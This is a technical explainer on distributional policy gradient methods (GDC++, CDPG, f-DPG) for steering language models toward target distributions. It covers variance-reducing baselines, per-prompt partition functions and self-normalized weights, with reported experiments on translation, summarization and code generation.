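The variance-minimizing baseline is an average of the pseudo-reward in which each text is weighted by the squared length of its gradient. It equals the ordinary average if the pseudo-reward and the squared length are uncorrelated. Korbak and colleagues derive this baseline and note that practitioners rarely use it. It would suit DPG badly because it requires the gradient length of each text and changes with the policy, so one could no longer pool old samples.

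The table compares the options for the four-text example. The last three columns use the actual gradients for a softmax with one score per text. All numbers use p rather than P.

| Policy (A, B, C, D) | Second moment of w | Second moment of w − 1 | Gradient variance: no baseline | Gradient variance: usual baseline | Gradient variance: best constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01) | 33.3 | 32.3 | 58.1 | 54.7 | 40.9 |
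| (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.57 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the best constant is about 9.7, while the usual baseline is 1. The policy gives A 90% of the probability, so A's gradient is very short and the weighted average depends mostly on the other texts. By the second row, the best constant is 1.12, and the usual baseline does almost as well.

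### Experiments with GDC++

Korbak and colleagues compared GDC++ with the original GDC on ten tasks for GPT-2 small. Six tasks filter for the word "amazing", the word "WikiLeaks", words from a science list, words from a politics list, positive sentiment, or negative sentiment. The other four start from GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. They require half of the biographies to be about women, each of four topics to appear in 25% of texts, or half of the biographies to be about women in combination with a single topic. The default batch had 512 texts of 40 tokens. Each run made 4,500 updates, used about 2.3 million texts, and took roughly five days on two V100 GPUs.

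The table gives the final results, with GDC first and GDC++ second in each pair. For the filters, "requirement met" is the share of texts that pass. For the other tasks, it is a score from 0 to 1 averaged over the requirements.

| Task | Requirement met | KL(p‖π) | KL(π‖a) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "amazing" | 0.65 / 0.69 | 2.57 / 2.10 | 5.06 / 4.74 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 0.75 / 0.77 | 3.22 / 2.21 | 7.96 / 7.53 |
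| Science words | 0.52 / 0.54 | 2.27 / 1.78 | 2.89 / 2.11 |
| Politics words | 0.58 / 0.49 | 2.70 / 2.01 | 2.49 / 1.35 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.59 / 0.60 | 1.68 / 1.67 | 1.89 / 1.88 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.52 / 0.51 | 1.72 / 1.66 | 1.79 / 1.63 |
| Half women | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.33 | 0.71 / 0.66 |
| Four topics | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.53 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.76 |
| Half women, all sports | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.24 / 0.87 | 2.65 / 2.35 |
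| Half women, all science | 0.68 / 0.70 | 1.52 / 1.41 | 3.92 / 3.83 |

GDC++ met the requirement more often than GDC on seven tasks and stayed closer to the original model on all ten. Korbak and colleagues also report a lower forward KL on all ten, but in their figures GDC did better on the sports task. The pass rates differ by only a few points on most tasks. The clearest gains are in forward KL on the two single-word and two word-list tasks, where it fell by between 0.47 and 1.01. The baseline had little effect on the two sentiment tasks, where passing texts are common from the start.

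The forward KLs of the last four tasks are less reliable. The paper lists a divergence of 0.00 for the original model on the science task, but the true value must be at least −log 0.012, or about 4.4, because every text under p is about science and Khalifa and colleagues found that only 1.2% of the original model's biographies are.

The baseline made a much larger difference with small batches. Korbak and colleagues reran the "amazing" and four-topic tasks with batches of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 texts. On "amazing" with batches of 256, GDC++ reached a pass rate of 50% after 1 million texts, while GDC never did. With batches of 2,048, GDC++ needed 4 million texts. It therefore needed a quarter as many texts with the smaller batches, but about twice as many updates (roughly 3,900 instead of 1,950). GDC++ also did better and trained more steadily than GDC on the four-topic task, again most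 clearly with small batches.

The difficulty of the "amazing" task depends on how often GPT-2 produces the word, which is uncertain here too. Korbak and colleagues' main text gives a frequency of 0.0001, while a caption in their appendix gives 0.001, as the other papers do. Their results suggest about 0.0024, since they list the original model's forward KL, which equals −log Z, as 6.02. The word would initially appear in only about one in 39 batches of 256 at a frequency of 0.0001, but in almost half of them at 0.0024. The comparison between GDC and GDC++ still holds because both faced the same task, but the word may have been much less rare than the main text suggests.

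### Why the gains exceed the on-policy estimate

The on-policy calculation predicts that the baseline has almost no benefit at the start of such a task. For a word with frequency 0.001, the baseline lowers the second moment from 1,000 to 999. Three things could explain why GDC++ still did much better with small batches.

The simplest explanation is timing. With batches of 256, GDC failed to get 50% of its outputs to pass, and by the time a policy passes that often, the baseline can remove much of the noise. In the second row of the four-text table, half of the outputs pass and the baseline halves the gradient variance.

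The KL-adaptive loop also keeps q fixed while π moves, so the on-policy formula soon stops applying. Off-policy, and again treating gradient lengths as equal, the relevant second moments are

without the baseline: Σₓ p(x)²/q(x), and with it: Σₓ (p(x) − π(x))²/q(x)

If q is still a and the policy has reached (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), the baseline lowers the second moment from 33.3 to 9.3. If the policy has reached p, the baseline lowers the second moment to zero, however poor the proposal is. The baseline can therefore remove most of the noise fairly early in a run, once the policy is closer to p than the proposal is.

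It can also add noise if the policy shifts probability towards failing texts that the proposal rarely samples. For example, with q = (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and π = (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1), the second moment rises from 2.2 to 4.7, mostly because of B.

Korbak and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the off-policy explanation. They tracked the variance of the gradient, the variance of the advantage and the average absolute advantage on the "amazing" and half-women tasks, with three random seeds per task. Both variances were lower for GDC++. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a variance, so with on-policy sampling from the same policy, the advantage would have had the same variance with or without the baseline. The drop in this variance must come from the difference between π and q, or from GDC++ having reached better policies by the time of measurement, and the comparison doesn't separate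 these causes.

Results from purely on-policy training are also consistent with this. Go and colleagues sample from the current policy at every step, so the off-policy saving doesn't apply. In their ablation on "amazing", a baseline helped all four versions of the algorithm, and it helped the reverse-KL version most.

The third possible explanation has little to do with variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares pairs of baselines placed equally far above and below the variance-minimizing one. Both give gradients with the same variance, but the lower baseline makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it has just tried, which the paper calls committal behaviour, while the higher one makes it try alternatives. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this tendency by how fast an action's probability would approach one if that action happened to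 be sampled at every step.

To repeat the experiment with DPG, suppose that on-policy sampling in the four-text example happens to return only C. Without a baseline, the weight p(C)/π(C) is always at least 2/3, so every update raises π(C) toward one. With the baseline, the multiplier is proportional to p(C)/π(C) − 1, which reaches zero when π(C) = 2/3. The policy therefore stops at the correct probability for C even though it never sampled D.

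This works only with an accurate Z. If we estimate Z from the same batch of Cs, the estimate equals P(C)/π(C), every advantage is zero, and the policy doesn't change. Pooling past samples can prevent this if earlier batches contained enough Ds. The two papers on committal behaviour study ordinary rewards, so their results may not apply to DPG. The GDC++ experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

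### The advantage as a measure of distance

The average absolute advantage, the third quantity that Korbak and colleagues tracked, shows how far the policy is from the target. Dividing the advantage by Z and averaging its absolute value gives

E_{x∼q}[ | p(x)/q(x) − π(x)/q(x) | ] = Σₓ | p(x) − π(x) |

Multiplying by q(x) cancels the proposal in both denominators. The total variation distance is half of this sum, so the average is twice the distance. The factor of two arises because probability missing from some texts must be in excess on others, and the sum counts both.

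With P instead of p, as in the definition of A(x), the average absolute advantage is 2Z times the total variation distance. In the four-text example at π = a, it is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 ≈ 0.058. Z is constant within a task, so the average still tracks progress on that task, but comparing tasks requires dividing by Z first. Korbak and colleagues found that the average absolute advantage tended to fall during training, along with the total variation distance.

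### The negative term in contrastive twist learning

A similar correction appears in a method that did not start from baselines. A twist function ψ scores the opening of a text by how promising it is as the start of a text from p. Contrastive twist learning, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper, trains ψ by matching openings of every length t. It defines a distribution μₜ proportional to a(x₁:ₜ)ψ(x₁:ₜ), where x₁:ₜ is the first t tokens, and minimizes the sum of the forward KLs from p's distribution over openings to μₜ. They chose the forward KL partly in the hope that errors at early tokens would not eliminate openings that could still lead to good texts. For each length, the update direction is

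E_{x₁:ₜ∼p}[ ∇log ψ(x₁:ₜ) ] − E_{x₁:ₜ∼μₜ}[ ∇log ψ(x₁:ₜ) ]

The first term raises the scores of openings from the target, and the second lowers the scores of openings that score highly under the current ψ. The second term is essential for a freely chosen ψ because it is the gradient of μₜ's normalizer. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* notes that dropping such a term also biases the gradient in energy-based models.

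Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, found a form of ψ that makes the second term optional. They train one language model, π, to find bad outputs so that they can make those outputs rarer in another model, a. They set ψ(x₁:ₜ) to π(xₜ | x₁:ₜ₋₁)/a(xₜ | x₁:ₜ₋₁). Under μₜ, the first t − 1 tokens then come from a and the last one from π, so μₜ already sums to one. The negative term averages to zero, and the positive terms for all lengths add up to E_{x∼p}[∇log π(x)], which is DPG's gradient.

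They suggest that the negative term may act like a baseline, lowering variance and discouraging committal behaviour. In their first test, the small model DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens. DPG and contrastive learning performed similarly at training the searching model. On a larger problem, DPG gave a worse trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad outputs.

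They traced one failure to prompts for which every sampled text was the same. Because their weights summed to one, DPG raised that text's probability regardless of its target probability, which made it more likely to fill the next batch too. In the contrastive version, the two terms cancelled and the policy did not change. The thought experiment with C gives the same result when we estimate Z from the current batch. With an accurate Z from earlier samples, the update would instead lower an overused text's probability.

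According to the 2025 paper, the contrastive update also has no noise at the optimum, whereas DPG's does. With this choice of ψ, that is generally true only for the first token. Even when π = p, the earlier tokens in μₜ still come from a, so μₜ differs from p's distribution over openings unless a and p agree on those tokens. The baseline of Korbak and colleagues compares p(x) with π(x) for the whole text, so all the advantages are zero when π = p.

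## Targets that depend on the prompt

The methods described so far fit a policy to a single target distribution. Most uses of language models start from a prompt, such as a sentence to translate or a document to summarize, and each prompt needs its own distribution over outputs. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) extended DPG to this case as conditional DPG (CDPG) in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*. Unlike GDC++, which was published the same year, CDPG uses no baseline.

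### One target per prompt

Let a(x|c) be the probability that the original model gives to a text x after the prompt c. The filter b(x, c) can now look at both. For example, it can check that a summary x names only people who appear in the document c. Each prompt has its own target and its own partition function:

P_c(x) = a(x|c) b(x, c), Z_c = Σₓ P_c(x), p_c(x) = P_c(x)/Z_c

With a filter, Z_c is the original model's pass rate on that prompt. One policy π(x|c) has to approximate all of these targets, so CDPG minimizes the cross-entropy averaged over prompts:

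L = E_{c∼τ}[ CE(p_c, π(·|c)) ]

Here τ is the distribution from which the training prompts come. As before, L differs from the average forward KL only by a constant. Repeating the derivation of on-policy DPG for each prompt gives the update direction

E_{c∼τ} E_{x∼π(·|c)}[ (P_c(x) / (Z_c π(x|c))) ∇log π(x|c) ]

### Why Z_c has to stay

With a single target, dropping 1/Z only rescales the learning rate. With many prompts, dropping 1/Z_c multiplies each prompt's contribution by a different number:

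E_{c∼τ} E_{x∼π(·|c)}[ (P_c(x)/π(x|c)) ∇log π(x|c) ] = E_{c∼τ}[ Z_c · E_{x∼p_c}[ ∇log π(x|c) ] ]

Following this direction minimizes the average of Z_c · CE(p_c, π(·|c)), so a prompt with Z_c = 0.5 gets 50 times the weight of one with Z_c = 0.01. No single learning rate suits both, and Adam can't correct the imbalance because it acts only on the combined gradient. The weighting also favours the prompts for which the policy starts closest to the target. The forward KL at the start of training is −log Z_c, which is 0.69 for Z_c = 0.5 and 4.61 for Z_c = 0.01.

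Fine-tuning on accepted samples has the same bias if we draw the same number of texts for every prompt and pool the accepted ones, because most of the training set then comes from easy prompts.

If the policy is flexible enough to match every p_c, the weights don't change the optimum, because matching every p_c minimizes each prompt's loss. The weights only slow learning on the hard prompts. If each prompt had its own parameters and we used plain gradient steps, 1,000 updates in the example would move the policy on the hard prompt about as far as 20 updates would move it on the easy one.

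If the policy can't match every prompt's target at once, the weights change the optimum. As an extreme case, suppose that the policy must have the same distribution for both prompts, and that 90% of texts begin with "The" under the easy prompt's target but only 10% under the hard prompt's. With equal weights, the best policy begins 50% of its texts with "The", and the forward KL is 0.37 on both prompts. With weights of 0.5 on the easy prompt and 0.01 on the hard one, the best share is 88%. The divergence falls to about 0.001 on the easy prompt and rises to 1.63 on the hard one.

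Real networks are somewhere in between. They can respond differently to different prompts, but training on one prompt affects their outputs on others. Training also stops after a limited number of updates, so a network that learns 50 times more slowly on one prompt may never get near that prompt's target.

### The CDPG algorithm

CDPG therefore estimates Z_c separately for each prompt:

1. Set π to the original model a.
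2. Draw N prompts from τ.
3. For each prompt, draw M texts from π(·|c) and average P_c(x)/π(x|c) over them to get an estimate Ẑ_c.
4. Store every text in a buffer together with its prompt and Ẑ_c, and shuffle the buffer.
5. For each text in the buffer, update θ ← θ + α · (1/(Ẑ_c + ε)) · (P_c(x)/π(x|c)) · ∇log π(x|c), where ε is a small constant.
6. Return to step 2.

The texts come from the current policy, so there is no frozen proposal and no KL test. Shuffling keeps the updates from going through the prompts one at a time. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, the buffer held exactly one batch.

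The constant ε prevents division by zero when none of the M texts passes. P_c(x) is then zero for all of them, so the update is zero too. When Ẑ_c is much larger than ε, the constant has almost no effect.

N and M were both 32 for the two tasks with the language model T5, and 32 and 64 for code. A run of 1,000 iterations therefore used about 1 million texts for T5 and 2 million for code. With 5,000 training prompts, each prompt came up about six times. A running average like the one GDC keeps for Z would build up slowly at that rate. CDPG instead estimates Z_c from scratch each time a prompt comes up.

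### Self-normalized weights

CDPG uses the same M texts to estimate Z_c and to compute the gradient. Write w(x) = p_c(x)/π(x|c) and ignore ε. The unknown Z_c cancels, and the average update for one prompt becomes

Σⱼ ( w(xⱼ) / Σₖ w(xₖ) ) ∇log π(xⱼ|c)

The weights for each prompt now sum to one. This is self-normalized importance sampling, which Bornschein and Bengio used in 2014. It limits the effect of a single huge weight, since no text can count for more than its prompt's full share of the batch.

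The price is some bias. Both the weighted sum and the sum of the weights are correct on average, but, as *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* notes, a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. For any function f with average μ under p_c, the bias is approximately

−(1/M) · E_{x∼π(·|c)}[ w(x)² (f(x) − μ) ]

A text with a large weight raises the denominator as well as the numerator, so its share grows less than it should. The method therefore underestimates the features of heavily weighted texts, which the policy most needs to learn.

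In the four-text example, suppose the policy has reached (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1), while the target gives C and D probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. D should then receive a third of the total weight.

| Samples per prompt (M) | D's average share of the weight | Expected step for D's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.316 | 0.216 |
| No limit | 0.333 | 0.233 |

With one sample, the weight is 1 whatever the text is, so the expected step is zero. With four samples, the expected step is half the correct length, and with 32 it is about 8% too short. The bias disappears when π = p_c, because all the weights are then equal. It therefore slows the approach to p_c but doesn't change the target, provided that the policy can match p_c and M is at least 2.

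This bias hardly matters for a single average, because the squared bias is of order 1/M² for bounded f, while the variance is of order 1/M (*A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods*). But CDPG averages over prompts, which reduces the variance but not the bias. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) discusses such nested averages. If the inner bias shrinks like 1/M, even the best division of C draws between N and M gives a mean squared error of order C^(−2/3), whereas unbiased inner estimates would give C^(−1). The paper also reviews work on training with biased gradients, which finds that the bias can leave a lasting error, change the speed of convergence or make no significant difference, depending on its size.

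### Prompts with no passing sample

The analysis by Deligiannidis and colleagues assumes that every weight is positive, so it doesn't cover filters. At the start of training, when π = a, the filter case is easy to work out directly. All passing texts have equal weights and are exact samples from p_c. If at least one of the M texts passes, the update is correct on average. If none passes, which happens with probability (1 − Z_c)^M, the update is zero. Hence

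expected update = [1 − (1 − Z_c)^M] × true gradient

*ANCORA* (2026), a paper on training models to write and solve their own problems, gives the same factor for a closely related estimator.

For Z_c = 0.006 and M = 200, about 30% of prompts yield no passing sample and so no gradient. With 32 samples, the number Korbak and colleagues list for T5, the share rises to 82%. The table shows how much of its proper weight each prompt receives on average. The constant-Z column is scaled so that a prompt with Z_c = 0.5 gets a weight of 1.

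| Z_c | Constant Z | CDPG, M = 32 | CDPG, M = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

CDPG weights prompts about equally as long as Z_c is well above 1/M. For prompts with Z_c far below 1/M, the factor is close to M·Z_c, so the hardest prompts are again weighted in proportion to Z_c, as if Z_c had been dropped.

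When only one of a prompt's texts passes, it receives all of that prompt's weight, and the policy copies everything about it, including wording unrelated to the requirement. At Z_c = 0.006, about half of the prompts with any passing text have exactly one if M = 200, and 91% do if M = 32.

For a fixed batch size, raising M means lowering N. With 1,024 texts and Z_c = 0.006, 32 prompts with 32 samples each give about 5.6 prompts with a gradient, while five prompts with about 200 samples each give about 3.6. Both give about six passing texts. A larger M therefore weights the prompts more fairly but covers fewer of them in each update.

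Research on reinforcement learning has met the same problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which averages ∇log π(x|c) over the passing texts only, where REINFORCE divides by the total number of samples. A lone pass among eight samples thus gets eight times the weight that REINFORCE would give it. If r is the policy's pass rate on a prompt, MaxRL aims to maximize log r, which can be written as a series:

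log r = −(1 − r) − (1 − r)²/2 − (1 − r)³/3 − …

The paper proves that with M samples, the expected update is exactly the gradient of the first M terms. Differentiating those terms gives [1 − (1 − r)^M] · ∇log r, which contains the same factor as above. With M = 1, this reduces to the gradient of r, and the method is REINFORCE. Increasing M therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise.

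For a filter target, MaxRL and CDPG take the same expected step when π = a. Their steps differ once π moves away from a, because MaxRL weights all passing texts equally, while CDPG weights them by a(x|c)/π(x|c). MaxRL in effect imitates the passing part of the current policy, so its target changes with the policy, while CDPG's stays at p_c. On mathematical problems, MaxRL needed up to 20 times fewer samples at test time than the popular method GRPO. This result supports normalizing each prompt separately, but it provides little evidence about whether imitating p_c helps, because MaxRL's target does not stay at p_c.

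One remedy is to draw more samples for hard prompts. In *SERA*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out that unequal factors can turn the direction of the summed gradient even when each prompt's own gradient points the right way. Dividing by the factor would correct the average, but it would amplify the noise and leave just as many prompts without a passing sample. They instead estimate each prompt's pass rate from earlier epochs and divide a fixed budget so that the factors are as equal as possible. The number of samples is then roughly inversely proportional to the pass rate. For two prompts with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.006 and a budget of 64 samples, their formula gives the hard prompt about 62, before any limits on the counts. The easy prompt's factor falls from 1.00 to 0.31, and the hard prompt's rises from 0.17 to 0.31.

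They tested this with MaxRL on image classification, where the exact gradient can be computed. With an average of 128 samples per image, the cosine similarity between the sampled and exact gradients was 0.63, compared with 0.43 for equal allocation. Noise also lowers the similarity, so these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from equal factors. CDPG could allocate samples in the same way. Kruszewski and colleagues instead put a lower bound on the estimate of Z_c in their later experiments with mathematical proofs.

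### Translation with digits

Korbak and colleagues tested CDPG on four requirements. An earlier workshop version, *Controlling Conditional Language Models with Distributional Policy Gradients*, covered only the three for summaries and code. For each task, they trained on 5,000 prompts without reference outputs and evaluated on 5,000 others. They compared CDPG with REINFORCE, with a version of reinforcement learning that penalizes departures from the original model *a*, and with an ablation that replaces every Z_c with the same constant.

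The translation task required T5-small to write numbers as digits when translating European Parliament debates from English into French. If "two" appears in the source, the translation must contain "2". CDPG raised the pass rate from 0.006 to about 0.7 and cut the average forward KL almost in half. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, hardly fell. In one sample, the CDPG model changed "six auditions" to "6 auditions" and left the rest of the original translation unchanged. The REINFORCE model filled its translations with long strings of digits, which met the requirement but ruined the text. The penalized version of REINFORCE barely changed the pass rate.

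CDPG reached this result although about 82% of prompts probably gave no gradient at first. If 0.006 is the average of Z_c over sampled translations, 82% is a lower bound, because any spread around that average increases the share of prompts without a passing text. The policy seems to have generalized from a few sentences to the rest, including the held-out ones.

The filter matches words without regard to meaning, so it requires a "1" in the French translation of "and one that has been cause for most debate". CDPG's translation contained no digit and failed, although a digit would have made it worse. So some of the remaining 30% are probably good translations.

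Korbak and colleagues estimate the forward KL for each prompt from self-normalized weights. With M samples, this estimate cannot exceed log M, which is about 3.5 for 32 samples, and a prompt with no passing sample contributes zero. If every Z_c were 0.006, the true divergence at the start would be 5.1, but the expected estimate with 32 samples would be about 0.6. The estimates become more accurate as more texts pass, so the reported reduction probably understates the real one.

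### Factual summaries

For summaries, the prompts were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the model was again T5-small. A summary passed if it contained at least four named entities, such as people, places or organizations, and all of them appeared in the article. This is a limited test of factual accuracy, because a summary can use the right names in a false sentence.

CDPG was the only method that steadily reduced the forward KL. Its summaries contained more named entities, and a larger share of them came from the article. They also included more of the entities found in the human-written summaries and scored higher on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with those summaries. The ROUGE-L improvement is surprising because training never used the human summaries. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the original model mentioned too few correct entities and that the requirement happened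 to correct this.

REINFORCE also produced many more entities, but they were no more likely to come from the article, and ROUGE-L fell.

### Code that compiles

The last two tasks used the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an open model similar in design to GPT-3. The prompt was the first line of a Python function, with its name and arguments, and the model had to write the body. One filter required the function to compile, and the other required it to have no violations of PEP8, the official Python style guide.

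The paper's main text states the compilability test backwards, giving a score of 1 to functions that raise an exception. The appendix gives the correct version, in which a function passes if Python's `compile_command` returns a code object. Defining a function in Python doesn't run its body, so the test checks only syntax, and a function that passes may still do the wrong thing or crash.

CDPG raised the share of functions that compile from around 40% to around 65%. In the PEP8 task, it reduced the average number of violations, which was about 4 for the original model. More functions also compiled in that task, because many PEP8 violations are also compilation errors.

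REINFORCE made the model's functions shorter, which is an easy way to get code to compile, while the penalized version made them long, simple and repetitive. CDPG kept the length and structural complexity of the original model's functions. It also preserved the frequencies of rare tokens, which the two reinforcement learning methods tended to lose.

### Replacing Z_c with a constant

The ablation with constant Z follows the objective derived above, which weights each prompt in proportion to Z_c. CDPG beat it by a wide margin on translation. On summaries, the ablation improved less than CDPG on every measure, and its forward KL began to rise again after about 500 iterations. On code, the two methods were much closer, especially for compilability.

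Korbak and colleagues explain this pattern by how much Z_c varies between prompts. They divide the standard deviation of Z_c by its mean and find a lower value for the code tasks than for summarization. If Z_c were the same for every prompt, a single constant could replace it exactly.

This explanation is consistent with the mathematics. For a filter, Z_c lies between 0 and 1, so if its mean is m, its standard deviation is at most √((1 − m)/m) times the mean. This factor is 1.2 for a mean of 0.4, as in the compilability task, and 12.9 for a mean of 0.006. The imbalance can therefore be much larger for rare requirements than for common ones.

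The evidence for it is weaker, because the comparison covers only three tasks with two different models and leaves out translation, where CDPG's advantage was clear. The Z_c values are also estimates, and sampling noise makes them look more spread out when passing texts are rare. With a mean of 0.006 and 32 samples per prompt, the ratio would be about 2.3 even if every prompt had the same Z_c.

Translation is also the task where the two methods should start out most alike. If every Z_c is near 0.006, most prompts with a passing text have exactly one, and both methods give each of these texts the same weight. CDPG's advantage must then come from later in training or from a minority of prompts with a much higher Z_c. Such a minority is plausible because a sentence with three numbers needs three digits and should pass far less often than a sentence with one.

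### An outside test of DPG

In a 2024 paper on sampling from language models, Zhao and colleagues trained policies with DPG on three tasks, using self-normalized weights wherever they lacked exact samples. Two of the tasks had a single target each. A small model trained on children's stories had to write toxic openings, and GPT-2 Medium had to write one-star product reviews. Each target was the original model's probability of a text multiplied by a classifier's probability that the text was toxic or a one-star review. Zhao and colleagues used these probabilities instead of a pass/fail cutoff so that training could make progress before the model had produced a text that passed.

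In the third task, the story model had to write 15 tokens that lead into a given continuation of 10 tokens. The continuation is the prompt c, and the target is p_c(x) ∝ a(x)a(c|x), so Z_c is the probability that the original model would write any 15 tokens followed by c.

| Task | Length | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic stories | 20 tokens | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| One-star reviews | 10 tokens | 0.57 | 0.72 |
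| Leading into a continuation | 15 tokens | 4.90 | 13.27 |

The results are averages over five runs. Zhao and colleagues measured the forward KL on exact samples from the target, so these figures aren't capped at log M. They used 2,000 samples for each of the first two tasks and, in the third, one sample for each of 2,000 continuations.

On the third task, DPG had the lowest divergence in both directions of the six methods compared, but it needed neither importance weights nor an estimate of Z_c. If we draw 25 tokens from the original model and treat the last 10 as the prompt, the first 15 are an exact sample from that prompt's target, so DPG reduces to supervised training. The result therefore supports the forward KL as an objective for conditional targets, but doesn't test the importance weights. On the other two tasks, where DPG did use weights, contrastive twist learning reached a slightly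 lower forward KL.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the weights worsened the fit by repeating those two tasks with exact samples, obtained by rejection sampling. For the same number of samples, DPG's forward KL on toxic stories was 1.50 with exact samples and 2.48 with weighted ones. On reviews, it was 0.58 and 0.69. However, exact samples took so much longer to collect that they allowed far fewer updates. With its full run of 2,048 updates, the weighted version reached the values in the table, 1.12 on toxic stories and 0.57 on reviews.

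## Other divergences and clipped weights

DPG multiplies each text's gradient by p(x)/π(x), which has no upper limit, and subtracting a baseline doesn't change that. To address this, Go and colleagues kept the target but changed the measure of distance from it. Their method, f-DPG, works with a family of divergences, and they call the original forward-KL version KL-DPG. Kruszewski and colleagues later used one subfamily of these divergences to train a theorem prover and also clipped the gradient multipliers.

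### One gradient formula for many divergences

An f-divergence measures how far the ratio π(x)/p(x) is from 1. We choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it over the target:

D_f(π||p) = Σ_{x: p(x)>0} p(x) f( π(x)/p(x) ) + f′(∞) · Σ_{x: p(x)=0} π(x)

The second sum covers texts that the target excludes, such as those that fail a filter. There the ratio is infinite, and f′(∞), the slope that f approaches for large ratios, sets the penalty per unit of probability. Go and colleagues prove that

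∇D_f(π||p) = E_{x∼π}[ f′( π(x)/p(x) ) ∇log π(x) ]

The proof takes three steps:

1. For a text with p(x) > 0, the chain rule gives ∇[ p(x) f(π(x)/p(x)) ] = f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇π(x), because the factors of p(x) cancel.
2. For a text with p(x) = 0, the gradient of its term is f′(∞)∇π(x). This has the same form if we read π(x)/0 as infinity.
3. Replacing ∇π(x) with π(x)∇log π(x) and summing over all texts gives an average over texts from π.

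The theorem needs the policy to give positive probability to every text that the target allows, which a softmax guarantees. Training moves against the gradient, so the pseudo-reward is −f′(π(x)/p(x)). (The pseudocode in the paper adds f′ where it should subtract it, so anyone who followed it literally would increase the divergence.)

The table shows four choices of f. The last two columns give the pseudo-rewards in the four-text example at the start of training, when p/π is 33.3 for the passing texts C and D.

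| Divergence | f(t) | Pseudo-reward | Passing text | Failing text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | −log t | p/π | 33.3 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | log(p/π) − 1 | 2.5 | −∞ |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(1 − t) | 0.5 if p > π, −0.5 if p < π | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | 2.8 | −0.69 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both p and π with their average, so it is symmetric in p and π. Since f is convex, f′ never decreases, so every f-divergence gives a text that π underweights at least as high a pseudo-reward as one it overweights. The pseudo-reward grows in proportion to p/π for forward KL and logarithmically for Jensen-Shannon, while for total variation it doesn't grow past the threshold.

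The first row is on-policy DPG. The second row gives the usual reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. To see this, set the target to p(x) = a(x)exp(r(x)/β)/Z. The pseudo-reward is then

log(p(x)/π(x)) − 1 = r(x)/β − log(π(x)/a(x)) − log Z − 1

The last two terms are constants, so they don't affect the expected gradient. Multiplying the rest by β gives r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x)), which is the penalized reward.

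The reverse KL to a strict filter target is always infinite, so the first failing text would receive a pseudo-reward of minus infinity. Go and colleagues therefore used reverse KL only with softened targets. With β = 0.1, a failing text's initial pseudo-reward is only 10 lower than a passing text's.

Forward KL has two practical advantages over the total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergences. First, to sample from another proposal q, we multiply the pseudo-reward by π(x)/q(x), and for forward KL, π cancels and leaves the weight p(x)/q(x). Second, for a single target, an error in Z only rescales the forward-KL update, whereas for total variation it moves the threshold between reward and penalty.

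### Experiments with four divergences

Go and colleagues compared the four objectives on 13 tasks, mostly with GPT-2 small. KL-DPG had its worst results on the four tasks that required a particular word ("amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" or "Wikileaks"). The other three objectives did better on these tasks, even as measured by forward KL, which only KL-DPG directly minimizes. On average, 45% of KL-DPG's outputs contained the required word, compared with 60% for total variation, 66% for Jensen-Shannon and 60% for reverse KL. The outputs were about equally diverse.

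The experimental setup, if anything, favored KL-DPG. The researchers tuned the learning rate and other settings for KL-DPG, then reused them for the other objectives. KL-DPG also used the exact average of its pseudo-reward as a baseline, while the others used a moving estimate.

The gap remained with batches of 2,048 texts, so small batches do not explain it. It also remained when a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews was trained to match the original GPT-2. The policy can match this target, so the limits of the policy family do not explain the gap either. In this test, the other three objectives made quick progress, while KL-DPG moved away from the target in total variation. The policy trained with reverse KL lost much of its diversity early but later recovered it, which suggests that an early collapse need not be permanent in such cases.

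KL-DPG failed in some cases, but it steadily reduced all four divergences on a sentiment task with the target a(x)φ(x)¹⁰, where φ(x) is a classifier's probability that the text is positive. The reverse KL objective did by far the best on reverse KL itself but failed to reduce the other three divergences, and its outputs were the least diverse. Jensen-Shannon did best overall. The objectives ranked in roughly the same order on this task as the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

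Across the tasks, KL-DPG tended to produce diverse outputs that aligned poorly with the requirement, while reverse KL tended to give high alignment and low diversity. Jensen-Shannon was on the Pareto frontier in every experiment for which Go and colleagues plotted one, so they recommend it as a reasonable default.

### Noise and its alternatives

Go and colleagues attribute KL-DPG's weakness to the variance of its pseudo-rewards, which had the largest standard deviation on the word tasks in their plots.

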